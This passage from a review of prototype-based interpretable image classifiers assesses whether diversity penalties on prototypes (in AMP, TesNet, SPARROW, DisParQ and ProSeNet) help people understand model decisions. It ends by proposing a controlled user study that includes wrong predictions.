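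Jia and colleagues credit the perpendicular prototypes with preventing redundancy, but the comparison can't isolate this effect. AMP also has two penalties that act on the image, and it switches off unneeded prototypes. If participants saw fewer pictures from AMP, that alone could have made its explanations seem more concise. They trained versions of AMP without the perpendicularity requirement and without the overlap penalty, but report only automatic scores for them.

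Other studies offer only indirect comparisons. TesNet and SPARROW both penalise prototypes that point in similar directions. Davoodi and colleagues' participants accepted 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes but only 51.8% of SPARROW's, the highest and lowest shares in the study. The networks differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't show that one penalty works and the other fails. Participants also couldn't have identified duplicates, because they never saw several prototypes of the same class from one network side by side. The DisParQ study has the same limitation, since each question concerned a single prototype.

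Studies that varied only a diversity term used automatic measures and didn't test whether people understood the prototypes. When Pardyl and colleagues removed the term that keeps DisParQ's region features perpendicular, an automatic consistency score fell by 1.25 points, about as much as it varies between runs. Removing the term that spreads use across the whole set of prototypes lowered the score by 3.5 points. Ming and colleagues compared ProSeNet with and without its diversity penalty by plotting similarities.

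AMP, DisParQ and YoursProtoP all outperformed the methods they were compared with in studies run by their own developers. *HIVE* and the studies by Davoodi and colleagues and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues compared networks built by others and were more critical. The developers' studies may still be right about their newer methods, which the independent studies did not include.

A direct test would be to train one network with and without its diversity penalty, show people the same number of prototypes from each version, and ask them to predict that version's decisions. The task would have to be harder than telling a snowmobile from nine other everyday objects, because people can do that with two or three good pictures. Separating similar bird species would be more suitable if the participants know birds.

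The test should also include wrong predictions, because diversity could make explanations more persuasive without making them more useful. Three matches on the head, wing and tail look like stronger evidence than three matches on the same wing, even when the predicted species is wrong. Diverse prototypes could therefore lead people to trust wrong predictions even more than they did in *HIVE*.
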